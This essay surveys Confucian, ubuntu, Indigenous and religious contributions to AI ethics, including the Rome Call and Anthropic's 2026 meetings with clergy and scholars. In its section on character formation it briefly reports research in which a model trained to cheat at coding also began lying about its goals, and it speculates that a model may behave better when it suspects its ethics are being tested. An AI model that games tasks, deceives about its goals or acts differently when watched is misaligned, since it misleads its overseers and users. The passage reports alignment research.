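Hundreds of guests attended the 12th Nishan Forum on World Civilizations on 28 and 29 September 2026, near Confucius's supposed birthplace in Shandong. According to Xinhua's *Scholars explore how Confucian wisdom illuminates challenges in AI age* (2026), the forum has become an important platform for carrying out the Global Civilization Initiative. In November, nearly 300 people from more than 20 countries and regions attended a forum on mutual learning in Macao. Xinhua's *Forum in Macao explores cultural exchange from Silk Road to AI era* (2026) reports that Sam Hou Fai, who heads Macao's government, told them the Initiative offered a way to address cultural divides. The Macao programme included a session on AI and human values.

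Some of what people say at state-sponsored events is philosophical rather than diplomatic. At Nishan, Dimitra Amarantidou of Shandong University admitted that Confucius has no advice on regulating AI agents that "turn rogue". She thought he could help people ask what it means to be human, and that his stress on *ren* should remind them to "keep the humans at the center". She gave a reason for her view and admitted a limit, and someone could dispute it by quoting Song, who reads the tradition almost the other way.

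Jin Minqing, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called on the same forum to reject civilisational superiority and to uphold peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. No passage in the *Analects* could count against that. The list is government policy, so he seems unlikely to drop an item because a colleague had a good argument against it. Such statements are useful for reassuring delegations and signalling what a government might sign. They are best judged by what follows, such as whether the 5,000 training places are provided and who receives them.

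A speaker's job doesn't reliably show whether they are doing independent scholarship or defending state policy. In an academic journal article, *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路*, 张 (2024) writes that three of China's global initiatives, including the one on civilisation, transcend a Western approach to AI governance based on the clash of civilisations. The article has the form of scholarship but concludes that existing policy is correct. Philosophers can also be useful to governments without meaning to be. A writer for Big Think warns that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese thought can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions. That is a reason to check the claims, as Moeller did with one of them, rather than dismiss them.

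One test of an appeal to harmony is whether the speaker would apply it to their own side. Li Chenyang describes Confucian harmony as a process that needs tension and difference, and in the *Analects* the noble person harmonises without conforming, while the petty person does the reverse. Hu Jintao, then China's president, adopted "harmonious society" as a political slogan in 2004, and official norms for AI now call for "human–computer harmony". Officials who meant harmony in Li's sense would have to protect people who disagree with them. Li's definition also partly answers the worry that harmony in UNESCO's draft Recommendation would have left dissidents exposed, but only if governments adopted that definition along with the word.

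The philosopher Lin Anwu praises the Nishan Forum and uses the official phrase "mutual learning among civilisations" (文明互鉴) in the title of his paper, *“人工智能”时代“文明互鉴”之可能* (林, 2024). He fears that AI will push small cultures to the margins. He borrows from Husserl and Heidegger the idea that people understand themselves through others, and from the *Book of Changes* the idea of a civilisation that "knows where to stop" and doesn't expand and assimilate others without limit. He presents this restraint as a Chinese gift to the world, a message that suits official diplomacy. But the same principle would also require restraint from a Chinese company training a model for Tibetan schoolchildren.

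## Ubuntu and Indigenous thought in AI ethics

Ubuntu and Indigenous thought have entered AI ethics mostly through scholars, artists and engineers working without the backing of a government or AI company. They could speak more freely than an official at Nishan, but had little control over how others later used their ideas.

### From rationality to relationality

Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) starts from the question of what makes someone a person. Mhlambi, a computer scientist, thinks AI development has depended on a traditional Western view that persons are rational beings. Wright's *Research summary* (2020) explains that, in Mhlambi's account of Ubuntu, people instead become persons by serving their community and treating others well, and can lose and regain this standing. Whether they have it depends on social progress, social harmony and human dignity.

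Suppose the police use software that predicts who will commit a crime, and it gives a young man a high score. Critics usually object that such scores are inaccurate or biased. Mhlambi would object even to an accurate score, because the software reduces the man to data points and separates him from the people around him. He thinks this weakens both the man and his community.

The idea that people can lose their personhood is risky. Wright reports that someone who has harmed the community can be called *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person". The phrase doesn't deny that the offender is biologically human, but a ruler could easily use it against dissidents. Koretsky's objection to basing the right to life on reason applies here too, because a standard based on relationships could exclude outcasts. The usual reply is that everyone has dignity, while personhood in Mhlambi's sense is a moral achievement.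 This reply works only if rights depend on dignity alone.

In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), Mhlambi said that his approach of building AI by seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow" and that this was fine, a view few companies racing to release a model would share.

In *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), Sábëlo Mhlambi and the philosopher Simona Tiribelli argue that the principle of autonomy, as it stands in many AI guidelines, does not cover many of the ways people's autonomy is violated, including harms that are part of the legacy of colonisation. For example, a driver who accepts a delivery app's terms because no other work is available has formally consented but had little real choice. Mhlambi and Tiribelli propose a relational account of autonomy that draws on both ubuntu and existing moral philosophy.

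This mixture of sources is open to the objection that *Against Relationality* (2023) makes to the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane's alternative to Western rationalism, which is that it relies heavily on Western sources itself. The objection counts against anyone who claims to have left Western thought behind, but not against Mhlambi and Tiribelli's argument about consent, which could be right wherever its ideas came from.

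### Metz and the robot that saves your mother

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, uses African ethics against a particular target. In his chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), he argues that programmers should not make machines maximise utility, meaning the total of everyone's well-being. He gives four objections, each with cases:

- **Dignity.** A self-driving car carries two critically injured passengers and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. Killing one to save two would maximise utility, but it would fail to respect the pedestrian.
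- **Group rights.** Foreign powers enslave a small African people to mine minerals, and far more people gain than suffer. A utilitarian weapon would fight for the enslavers, whereas a just one would help the enslaved to rebel.
- **Family first.** A household robot should by default save your mother before a visitor, even if she is old and ill and the visitor is young and healthy.
- **Self-sacrifice.** A parent may set a care robot to save her sick child before herself, even if total well-being would be lower as a result.

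Metz, who is not a relativist, draws on African thought because he expects any long-standing philosophical tradition to have "some insight into the human condition", which is a simple version of the knowledge argument. He also grants that Kantians already accept human dignity and self-sacrifice, so the more distinctive lessons for a Western programmer are group rights and putting family first.

Putting family first is the harder of the two to apply. Metz extends it to a hospital robot that a doctor has programmed to nurse a long-standing patient. He thinks it would be wrong to let the robot neglect this patient whenever another doctor's patient had slightly greater needs. The other patient could reasonably call this preference favouritism, particularly in a public hospital. "Family first" doesn't define when partiality is a duty and when it is corruption, so someone has to decide.

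### A loan application

Suppose a market trader in Durban applies for a loan through an app. The app requests access to her contacts and mobile payments, and an AI system uses them to calculate her credit score.

Someone who starts from individual rights will ask whether the borrower understood the request and could refuse it, whether the lender needs all this data, and whether she can see her score and challenge it. Her contacts have rights too, so a strict lawyer might object to the lender copying their numbers. If the lender passes these tests, it may go ahead.

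Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a literature review, explains that relational approaches such as Ubuntu reject the idea that individuals can exercise data rights alone, because data about one person affects others and predictions depend on data from many people. The trader's payments may reveal her sister's debts. The lender could also use a model built from the whole market's records to score a stallholder who never agreed to anything. On this view, the traders should decide together what the lender may collect. Some scholars go further and propose a data commons, in which people govern data cooperatively as a shared resource.

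Ubuntu could also change what raises a borrower's score. If the trader sends a fifth of her earnings to relatives, a model may treat the payments as reducing her ability to repay. A lender who took ubuntu seriously would test that assumption before penalising her, because supporting relatives is part of what makes her trustworthy and those relatives may help her in a bad month.

Individual rights and ubuntu would both forbid a lender to shame a borrower by messaging her contacts when she pays late, as some lenders in Kenya have done. The two approaches disagree if she agrees to the terms but the traders' association rejects the app. A defender of individual rights would say the decision is hers, while a defender of ubuntu can answer that she is also giving away information about other people.

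A sensible compromise is for the association to limit what the lender may take from anyone, and for each trader to decide whether to apply. This still leaves a problem if the association's chairman sells goods on credit and does not want a competitor. The trader then needs a way to appeal against her own community, and the individual-rights approach is better at providing one.

### Trust as a relationship

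Writers on ubuntu and AI seldom work through a case in this much detail. According to Afrika Techno Policy, they tend to list the harms of AI, introduce ubuntu as a counterpoint, and stop at general praise for care and solidarity. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) likewise calls treatments of ubuntu and trust in the AI literature "somewhat superficial".

They object to the common assumption that trustworthiness is a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. Drawing on the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso, they describe trust as a relationship in which both sides accept duties and make themselves vulnerable. They offer four principles:

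- **Communitarianism:** the system should benefit the whole community, especially its marginalised members, who help to decide what it is for.
- **Respect for persons:** everyone has dignity, however well they can reason, and developers should treat people as members of communities as well as individual choosers.
- **Integrity:** developers do what is right even where the law doesn't require it, and repair the damage when they fail.
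- **Design publicity:** developers explain from the start what the system is for, what values it contains and why they designed it that way.

Amugongo and colleagues attach these principles to the ordinary stages of software development, because they doubt that another separate framework would have much impact. One of their two scenarios is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians and pharmacists would help to set its goals, choose its data and define success, for example as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without delays in treatment. Testers would check whether the advice was correct and whether anyone could use it to coerce a patient. If a recommendation caused harm, the team responsible would have to admit the failure and try to mend the relationship.

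Much of this is good practice that a developer could adopt without having heard of ubuntu, and Amugongo and colleagues concede that their principles may overlap with existing ones. But two of their requirements probably depend on ubuntu. They want communities to vet AI systems and consent to them collectively, in addition to each person's own consent. And in their second scenario, on education, they rule out an AI tutor meant to replace teachers, because they see education as something people do together. A company following this principle would have to give up such a tutor even if it were cheap and effective.

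The framework is still untested. Both scenarios are imaginary, and Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure the kind of trust they describe. They also contrast communal African societies with competitive Western ones, a generalisation like those Sen criticised about Asia.

### The workshops in Honolulu

In March 2019 a group of mainly Indigenous scholars, artists and engineers met at the University of Hawai‘i to ask how AI could contribute to the flourishing of "all humans and non-humans". Some of them returned in May to write. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group counts 35 participants, while Old Ways, New, an Australian firm that says it co-founded and funded the group, counts 40. The participants came from communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. The organisers included Jason Edward Lewis, who is Cherokee,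 Hawaiian and Samoan, and Angie Abdilla, who is Trawlwoolway, from Tasmania.

The result was the Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020). The Canadian Centre for Architecture's catalogue describes it as a collection of very different texts, including design guidelines, essays, artworks, poems and descriptions of prototypes. The contributors chose not to write a single statement on principle. They hold that Indigenous knowledge grows out of particular territories, so there is no single Indigenous view of AI. Publishing a collection also let them avoid claiming to represent hundreds of millions of people who had not chosen them.

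A protocol, in this sense, is a community's customary way of conducting a relationship, such as how to greet a guest or approach a sacred place. Under the guidelines, AI systems belong to the circle of relationships among humans and non-humans, and each community decides by its own protocols what place to give them. Some contributors start with the machine's materials. In an essay on building things ethically, the Oglala Lakota artist Suzanne Kite asks what people owe to the stones and metals in a computer, and so to the places where they are mined.

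In an article for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Lewis told Davidson that most AI guidelines centre on human beings, which does not fit most Indigenous methodologies. His point goes further than Song's claim about Chinese thought because it includes relationships with the machine itself. If people can owe something to a machine, the principle of human control may need qualifying. But the Indigenous guidelines leave the machine's status to each community, so they do not give developers a single answer that applies worldwide.

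### The CARE principles

The last of the guidelines concerns data. Indigenous communities should control how others collect, analyse and use their data, and should decide when to share it. The CARE principles, which Indigenous researchers drafted at a workshop in Botswana in 2018 and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the next year, set out a similar demand in four parts:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
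- **Authority to control:** they have the right to govern it.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data must show how it supports the people it comes from, including their languages and ways of life.
- **Ethics:** the people's rights and well-being come first at every stage, including in later uses that nobody planned.

The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance were written in response to the FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Suppose an archive holds recordings of elders telling stories that custom allows only in winter. A librarian following FAIR would label the recordings well and put them online. Under CARE, she would first have to ask the community whether the recordings should be online at all. The two sets of principles are compatible, since an archive can describe a recording publicly and still restrict access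 to it.

No court enforces the CARE principles, so a company that gathers text and audio from the open web can ignore them. The principles also don't specify who exercises a people's authority, and an elected council, a family and the person in the recording may all want different things.

### Losing the meaning and the control

Ubuntu has also been the name of a popular operating system since 2004, so many programmers knew the word before they knew the idea. The South African entrepreneur behind the system chose the name because the software was free to share, which gives it some connection to the idea. A company that put the Ubuntu saying "I am because we are" on its website but changed nothing else would be harder to defend.

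Careful writers can also lose a concept's meaning. Afrika Techno Policy reports an argument by Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025) about the electronic waste and other environmental costs that AI brings to African communities. They read ubuntu as placing nature in a chain of relations that includes ancestors, deities and future generations, so polluting it breaks a spiritual order as well as a regulation. If ubuntu just means caring for others, a company that dumps old servers near a village may have done enough by meeting every legal standard and paying compensation. On their reading, the payment does not repair the breach of the spiritual order.

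Metz deliberately leaves such beliefs out of his argument. He describes the traditional view that human dignity comes from vital force, an invisible energy from God, but says that his case against utilitarianism doesn't depend on it. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, criticises his wider theory on this point. She argues that Metz does metaphysics himself when he derives people's moral status from their properties, and asks whether he is rejecting only African metaphysics. If he is, outsiders who learn African ethics from him get the parts that were already easiest for them to accept. Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and applied ethics in the light of a relational moral theory*, replies to other critics and describes his theory as informed by relational values from Africa and elsewhere in the Global South. That description is fair, because he uses African sources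 to build a new theory rather than to report what Africans believe.

Schmer-Galunder thinks AI researchers are repeating a mistake from her own discipline, anthropology. Anthropologists took meanings out of their context and imposed categories on people who had no part in making them. She wants affected communities to have "interpretive sovereignty", the authority to say what their own practices mean.

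The people who live by an idea can lose control of it even when its advocates succeed in getting it into an international document. When governments weakened the ubuntu passage in UNESCO's Recommendation, no community had the standing to object or to ask UNESCO to drop the passage. Yilma accuses UNESCO of co-opting ubuntu.

### Keeping a tradition open to its critics

Interpretive sovereignty also carries a risk, because if only recognised custodians may say what ubuntu means, those custodians will often be senior men. This would disadvantage critics such as Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who use African feminist ethics to challenge patriarchal readings of ubuntu and point out that mines and waste sites in AI's supply chain displace and harm women farmers and carers. An AI company that treated ubuntu as too sacred to question would in effect side against these critics.

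Ubuntu has no unchanged original form to protect. Yilma notes that "a person is a person through other persons" became the standard description of ubuntu only in the early 1990s, and that its meaning varies across southern Africa. He cites the philosophers Matolino and Kwindingwi, who argue that industrialisation has displaced the setting in which ubuntu made sense. He also doubts how much ubuntu guides modern South Africa, where the interim constitution mentioned it but the final one does not.

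His evidence is weaker than it looks, because South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995 and several of the judges appealed to ubuntu in their reasons. Without authorisation from village elders, they argued about an old idea in public and used it to change modern criminal law, which is how a living tradition develops.

Treating ubuntu as the whole of African thought also makes that thought seem fixed. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* objects to this in bioethics because it hides African thinkers who start from movement and encounters with strangers. These thinkers do not insist on a sharp line between African and non-African ideas, so their work would be hard to treat as a protected heritage.

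The two worries are easier to reconcile if ideas, claims to represent a people, and cultural material are treated separately. Anyone should be free to borrow, criticise or reject the idea that people depend on one another. Saying that a product embodies ubuntu, or that the Lakota endorse it, is a claim about other people, who should be able to contradict it. Recordings, images and sacred knowledge need stronger protection, because using them without permission can cause harm that a bad argument about ubuntu can't.

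### Consent and credit

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in northern New Zealand, offers an example of consent in data collection. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud to help it build speech recognition for their language. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. The station regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence requires that the benefits go back to the people the recordings came from. Keoni Mahelona, one of the station's leaders, also contributed to the position paper.

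In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model whose training data included over a thousand hours of Māori from the web. Mahelona and his colleagues objected that they didn't know where the recordings had come from or whether anyone had agreed to their use. Whisper may well be useful to some Māori speakers, but they had no say in what it should do or who should profit from it. The objection fits the communal view of privacy in Oguine and colleagues' interviews.

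Consent is less clear for an idea, because nobody can license ubuntu. A company that wanted to use it in a model's guidelines could still pay its advisers and name those who want credit. It could also show them the final wording, since important changes often come late, and publish their objections with its reasons for overruling them. It should consult people who disagree about ubuntu, including its feminist critics. Wakanyi Hoffman, a scholar of ubuntu, took part in Anthropic's meetings in 2026, but no single adviser can represent all these views.

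If an adviser changes her mind, the company can quickly remove her name. If speakers withdraw their recordings, the company can delete the files, but a model already trained on them keeps what it learned unless the company retrains it. A developer who means to respect a refusal therefore has to ask the speakers before training begins.

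## Religious leaders and AI companies: the Rome Call and the Anthropic meetings

Religious leaders have tried to influence AI companies both by asking executives to sign a declaration and by talking to the people who train the models. The Vatican launched the declaration, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, in 2020, and companies, universities and leaders of many religions have since signed it. In 2026 Anthropic held private meetings with clergy and scholars about what it would mean for Claude to be good. The text of the Rome Call and its main signatories are public, but its effects are hard to find. The Anthropic meetings led to at least one experiment on a model, though only part of the discussion is public.

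### Six principles

Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia sponsored the Call as president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works mainly on bioethics. He signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020 with Brad Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly of IBM, Qu Dongyu of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister. According to the Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), Paglia said signing would commit companies in ways that affected their costs.

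That seems doubtful, because Microsoft already had six principles of its own. It was using them to guide product design by the time it published *AI is built on trust* (2018), and it names them in *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI*.

| Rome Call, 2020 | What it asks for | Microsoft, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can understand and explain AI systems | Transparency |
| Inclusion | Developers consider everyone's needs, so that everyone can benefit | Inclusiveness |
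| Responsibility | Somebody always answers for what a machine does | Accountability |
| Impartiality | AI systems neither create nor follow biases | Fairness |
| Reliability | AI systems work reliably | Reliability and safety |
| Security and privacy | AI systems are secure and respect users' privacy | Privacy and security |

The lists match line by line, so Microsoft could sign without changing anything. IBM likewise says that its own principles include all six.

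The full text of the Call, in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), includes further demands. Under the Call, people must know when they are dealing with a machine. Those affected by an automated decision should be able to learn the logic behind it, which the Call terms a "duty of explanation". Governments should also develop new rules for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

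The Call bases these demands on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not on scripture. It quotes Article 1, with "fellowship" in place of "brotherhood". The quotation includes the word "conscience", which the Declaration's drafters adopted after P. C. Chang spoke to them about *ren*, so the word now appears in a Vatican text that Microsoft has signed.

### From Rome to Hiroshima

Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call on 10 January 2023. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz was a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah signed for Abdallah bin Bayyah, the president of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. The Rome Call's *AI Ethics* (2023) gives their reasons. Weisz said that people are made in God's image, and that human creativity needs moral guidance from its Creator. Abdallah bin Bayyah quoted a prayer from the Qur'an, "My Lord, increase me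 in knowledge", and said that religions want inventions to respect human dignity.

So they accepted the same norms for different reasons, as the Chicago signatories had thirty years earlier. They seem to have learned little from each other, since they signed the same Call that the companies had signed in 2020. Rabbi David Rosen of the American Jewish Committee, in Rome Reports' *Muslim, Jewish, and Christian leaders come to Rome* (2023), valued the event for strengthening friendships and affirming values, a modest description that is probably accurate.

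Both bodies also have close ties to a state. The Chief Rabbinate is an Israeli state institution, and the Abu Dhabi Forum began under the patronage of the Emirati foreign minister. A Reform Jew in Chicago or a Shia Muslim in Beirut has little reason to regard either body as representing them.

In July 2024 leaders of Asian religions signed the Call in Hiroshima. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants. It argues that the Call is "representative of most people on the planet" because 85% of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition and leaders of all the major religions have signed.

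The signatures of religious leaders don't show that their followers agree. Most of those followers have never heard of the signatories, and nobody asked them. The problem is worse for some traditions, such as Confucianism, which the Japanese organisers list among the religions that took part. Confucianism has no single leader and no membership roll, so it's hard to say what would entitle anyone to sign for it.

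In Hiroshima, the participants issued a new appeal based on the Golden Rule. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal* (2024) calls for an immediate end to all armed conflicts and the abolition of nuclear weapons, and asks the world to avoid using AI "to harm or destroy life". A company that sells targeting software to an army could hardly accept that last request, although it could sign all six principles of the Rome Call.

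### Looking for a changed practice

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024) doesn't name a product that a company altered or withdrew in response to the Call, which Pope Francis set up the foundation to promote. The report covers the year to October 2023 and lists a university summit, more signatures, videos by Brad Smith and a research paper on AI and migration. When Cisco signed in April 2024, Paglia himself spoke of its "already present corporate commitment", according to the Vatican's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). Qualcomm and Salesforce joined in 2025.

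The most promising candidate for a change prompted by the Rome Call is probably IBM's decision in June 2020 to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. IBM had signed the Call, which singled out that technology, a little over three months earlier. But its chief executive announced the decision in a letter to Congress about racial justice, two weeks after police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and he cited the company's own principles. The Call may have helped in ways that nobody recorded. For example, an engineer who objects to a project can remind her managers that their president signed it.

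The Call requires even less of the religions than of the companies, although the Catholic Church runs thousands of hospitals and schools that buy software. A Catholic hospital could refuse to buy an AI assistant unless patients always knew they were talking to a machine and could find out why it gave the advice it did, two demands already in the Call. This purchasing rule would give companies a financial reason to comply and show that a religious signatory had changed its own practices.

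### Who went to Anthropic

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its research into what happens inside its models, began contacting religious thinkers in autumn 2025. Elizabeth Dias of the New York Times interviewed him and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers for a 29 September 2026 article, which The Salt Lake Tribune also published as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026).

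Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley, had earlier contributed to the drafting of Claude's constitution, according to Brussels Signal's *AI firm Anthropic turns to Christian leaders for advice on AI morality* (2026). On 30 and 31 March, fifteen Christian scholars met Anthropic staff in San Francisco. One of them, the Presbyterian minister Greg Cootsona, described the meeting in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. In April the company held a two-day interfaith meeting. Kadous's *The Coming Flood* (2026), a Muslim participant's account of it, lists Buddhists, Jews, Muslims, Catholics, Protestants and Hindus among the guests. By 19 May the company had talked with people from "more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups", according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), which doesn't name the groups.

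Many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research. Cootsona and Kadous also mention the Chatham House Rule, which the Cambridge and Beijing scholars had used. Kadous wasn't paid, but he got parking, meals and a few small gifts, including a mug and cloth-bound copies of the constitution and of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive.

Kadous reports that Anthropic's staff asked their guests to hold the company accountable from outside. The confidentiality terms make that harder, although a company has ordinary reasons to protect unpublished research. A guest who learned something alarming from an unpublished result could tell the public that she was alarmed but could not explain why.

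The terms matter especially because, according to Dias, the company wanted both to learn how to apply centuries of moral thought to AI models and to raise the possibility that the models are conscious. At a dinner in April, Olah sat beside Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar from Israel and former computer engineer who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness. Listening to the staff talk about Claude, Navon realised, "They're relating to it like a conscious being." He gathered that Olah's team thought Claude might deserve the kind of respect we owe a person.

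Many of the people Dias interviewed had arrived sceptical that AI models might have feelings or awareness. Some remained uneasy, but many left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few were persuaded. This change among the guests is the clearest change of mind reported from the meetings. They may well have had good reasons for it, but the company selected the evidence they heard over a day or two, and outsiders can't check any that remains unpublished.

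### Forming a character

Anthropic mainly asked its guests whether anything like moral formation, the slow process by which people acquire good character through practice, example and correction, could work for a model. Staff told Kadous's group that they put Claude in hypothetical situations, have another system (usually an older version of Claude) score its conduct against the constitution, and use the scores in training. They compared the constitution to a trellis and Claude to a vine, because nobody controls exactly how it grows.

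Kadous saw an Islamic parallel to Anthropic's finding that a model trained to cheat at coding problems also began to lie about its goals. In a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, each sin leaves a black dot on the heart, and the dots spread until they cover it unless the sinner repents. The resemblance is striking, though people can nearly always find one afterwards. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that they could largely prevent the wider misconduct by telling the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable in that exercise. The saying about the dots wouldn't have suggested this remedy, but another famous saying, that deeds count according to their intentions, might have. Kadous's parallel would be more useful to engineers if it led to a test, for instance of whether a model that practises admitting and repairing its mistakes is less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

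He also reports that people at the meeting found the constitution very Western and focused on the individual, with little about community or faith. It mentions neither ubuntu nor the *ummah*, the worldwide community of Muslims. Ignoring religions' methods also seemed to them a missed opportunity, because religions have spent thousands of years finding out where the training of character fails. Kadous left open whether Anthropic would respond.

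Cootsona's account shows how hard it can be to combine advice from different traditions. His group heard about an earlier discussion of users who might harm themselves out of despair. A Catholic had proposed that Claude remind such users that they are children of God, made in God's image, and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist thinker had replied that the problem is attachment and that people have no soul. Somebody suggested training Claude to integrate both answers, but Cootsona wondered how that could be done.

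A reply that simply combined Catholic and Buddhist teachings would tell a desperate person both that God made their soul and that they don't have one. Claude could instead ask what the person believes and answer from within that tradition, as a hospital chaplain might. To stay honest, it would have to explain the tradition's beliefs without claiming to share them, which may be less comforting. It could also keep to advice that both traditions would accept, such as calling a crisis line or a friend straight away. This is probably the most important thing to say, but it doesn't require theological expertise.

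### The reminder experiment

Anthropic's post describes one idea from the discussions that the company had already tried. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the discussion kept returning to how other people shape moral development. A mentor or sponsor can act as an external conscience, someone to turn to when others press you to act against your values.

Staff wondered whether something similar would help a model. They gave Claude a tool that it could call during a task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before an action with serious consequences, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When staff built the tool into Claude's decision-making, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several of Anthropic's internal alignment tests.

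The post gives no figures and doesn't name the tests, so a reader can't tell whether misconduct fell from 40% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing to reflect. Researchers could do so by giving Claude an otherwise identical tool that returned something irrelevant, such as the time of day. If Claude behaved just as well, the improvement would come from the pause. An ethics tool may also improve Claude's behaviour by making it suspect that somebody is testing its ethics. Researchers could check for that by offering the tool but having it return an empty message. Anthropic said in May that it planned to share more results soon.

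If the result holds up, Anthropic has learned something by its own standards, since an outside idea changed what its engineers did and they could measure the benefit. But they learned a technique rather than a value. If the hospital assistant, under pressure from the children, were about to tell their mother that she will recover, a timely reminder about honesty might stop it. The reminder only restates commitments the model already has, so the tool can't help decide which commitments a Confucian or a Catholic would want the model to have.

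It's also unclear how much religion contributed. The post describes the scholars in that session by their field and doesn't connect the idea with any faith. Several religions have comparable practices, such as the Jesuits' daily examination of conscience, but these usually take place within a life of prayer and among people who know one another. Unlike a mentor, a tool that returns a few lines of text can't notice that someone is making excuses.

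### Is religion a rule book?

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, thinks religions may not contain moral principles in the form that companies expect. He told Fauria (2026), in the Associated Press report *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, that people live their religions in "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways, and that doctrine, ritual and relationships all matter. He said the conventional view treats religion as a rule book, from which one could extract the moral principles and leave everything else behind. That view suits religions with scriptures, which for Keane really means the Abrahamic ones, Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that relies on it is likely to favour them and distort faiths that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics.

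A Japanese family that visits a Shinto shrine at New Year, for example, isn't following a moral code that the priest could dictate to an engineer. If the engineer asked for one, the priest might write one out of politeness, and the company would then have a version of Shinto ethics unknown to most worshippers.

Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of the study of religion, adds that even the list of religions is fairly recent. Before European scholars arrived, she says, the people who practised what we now call Buddhism and Hinduism didn't see them as clearly bounded traditions. A company that counts the religious groups it has consulted relies on these categories.

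Keane's objection is stronger against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, than against Anthropic. Altman wants ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Anthropic's staff asked how good character forms, which is closer to the practical side of religion that Keane wants people to notice, and they write in their post that they don't want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview.

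But Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, has a worry that applies to both companies. He says a living tradition can absorb outside ideas organically, whereas AI tends to mix everything together and so "makes sense of none of it". The proposal to integrate the Catholic and Buddhist answers to despair is a good example of this mixing. MacIntyre would probably have agreed with Carozza, since he thought people have to learn a rival tradition almost as native speakers before they can learn from it.

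Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, gives a favourable account of the meeting she attended, which included Christians of different denominations. Staff explained their models in layman's terms, and the guests then responded. The moral questions they discussed ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should use a chatbot to learn to read. She found the company's engagement with religion more rigorous than what she had seen at other technology companies, and compared the atmosphere to a good college campus. Her account suggests that the participants wanted more than a list of rules.

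Sullivan's evidence covers how well the staff listened but not what they did next. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, also thought they were sincere and rejected the charge of "ethics washing", or using religion's moral seriousness to improve the company's image. But he told Scientific American, in *The pope is warning about AI*, that his meeting also raised the question of "what do we do with this information now that we have it". The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives mean what they say, and would rather look at what they do and at the incentives in their business model. Her test seems better, partly because outsiders can apply it.

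### The disagreement with the pope

Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, a papal letter setting out Catholic teaching, on 25 May 2026. *Magnifica Humanitas* is about 40,000 words long and deals with protecting the human person in the age of AI. Olah spoke at the launch in the Vatican. He and the pope agreed that AI companies shouldn't settle these questions alone, but differed over whether a machine might have experiences.

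In his speech, Olah (2026) said that his team keeps finding "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". A state functionally mirrors fear if it does in the model roughly what fear does in a person, such as causing avoidance, whether or not the state feels like anything. Olah added that he didn't know what the findings meant but thought they warranted continued discernment. Hale (2026), in *NYT*, summarises Dias's report that Olah saw an advance copy a few days before the speech and proposed withdrawing because of what it said about AI consciousness. According to Hale, the pope held his ground.

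More research might not end this disagreement, because the two sides have, in MacIntyre's terms, no shared test. Olah treats a structure inside the model as evidence, even if he can't yet say of what. In Catholic teaching, human dignity comes from God, who creates each person's soul. A model whose internal states matched a person's exactly could therefore still lack what gives a person dignity. In 2020, the Rome Call described AI as technologies that "behave like rational actors but are in no way human".

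But many of the religious thinkers Dias interviewed came to take Olah's question seriously, while many people in technology still regard machine consciousness as a fringe idea, so this is not a dispute between religion and engineering. Religions also disagree with one another about machine consciousness. For example, a Buddhist who denies that anyone has a soul can't use the lack of one to tell a machine from a person.

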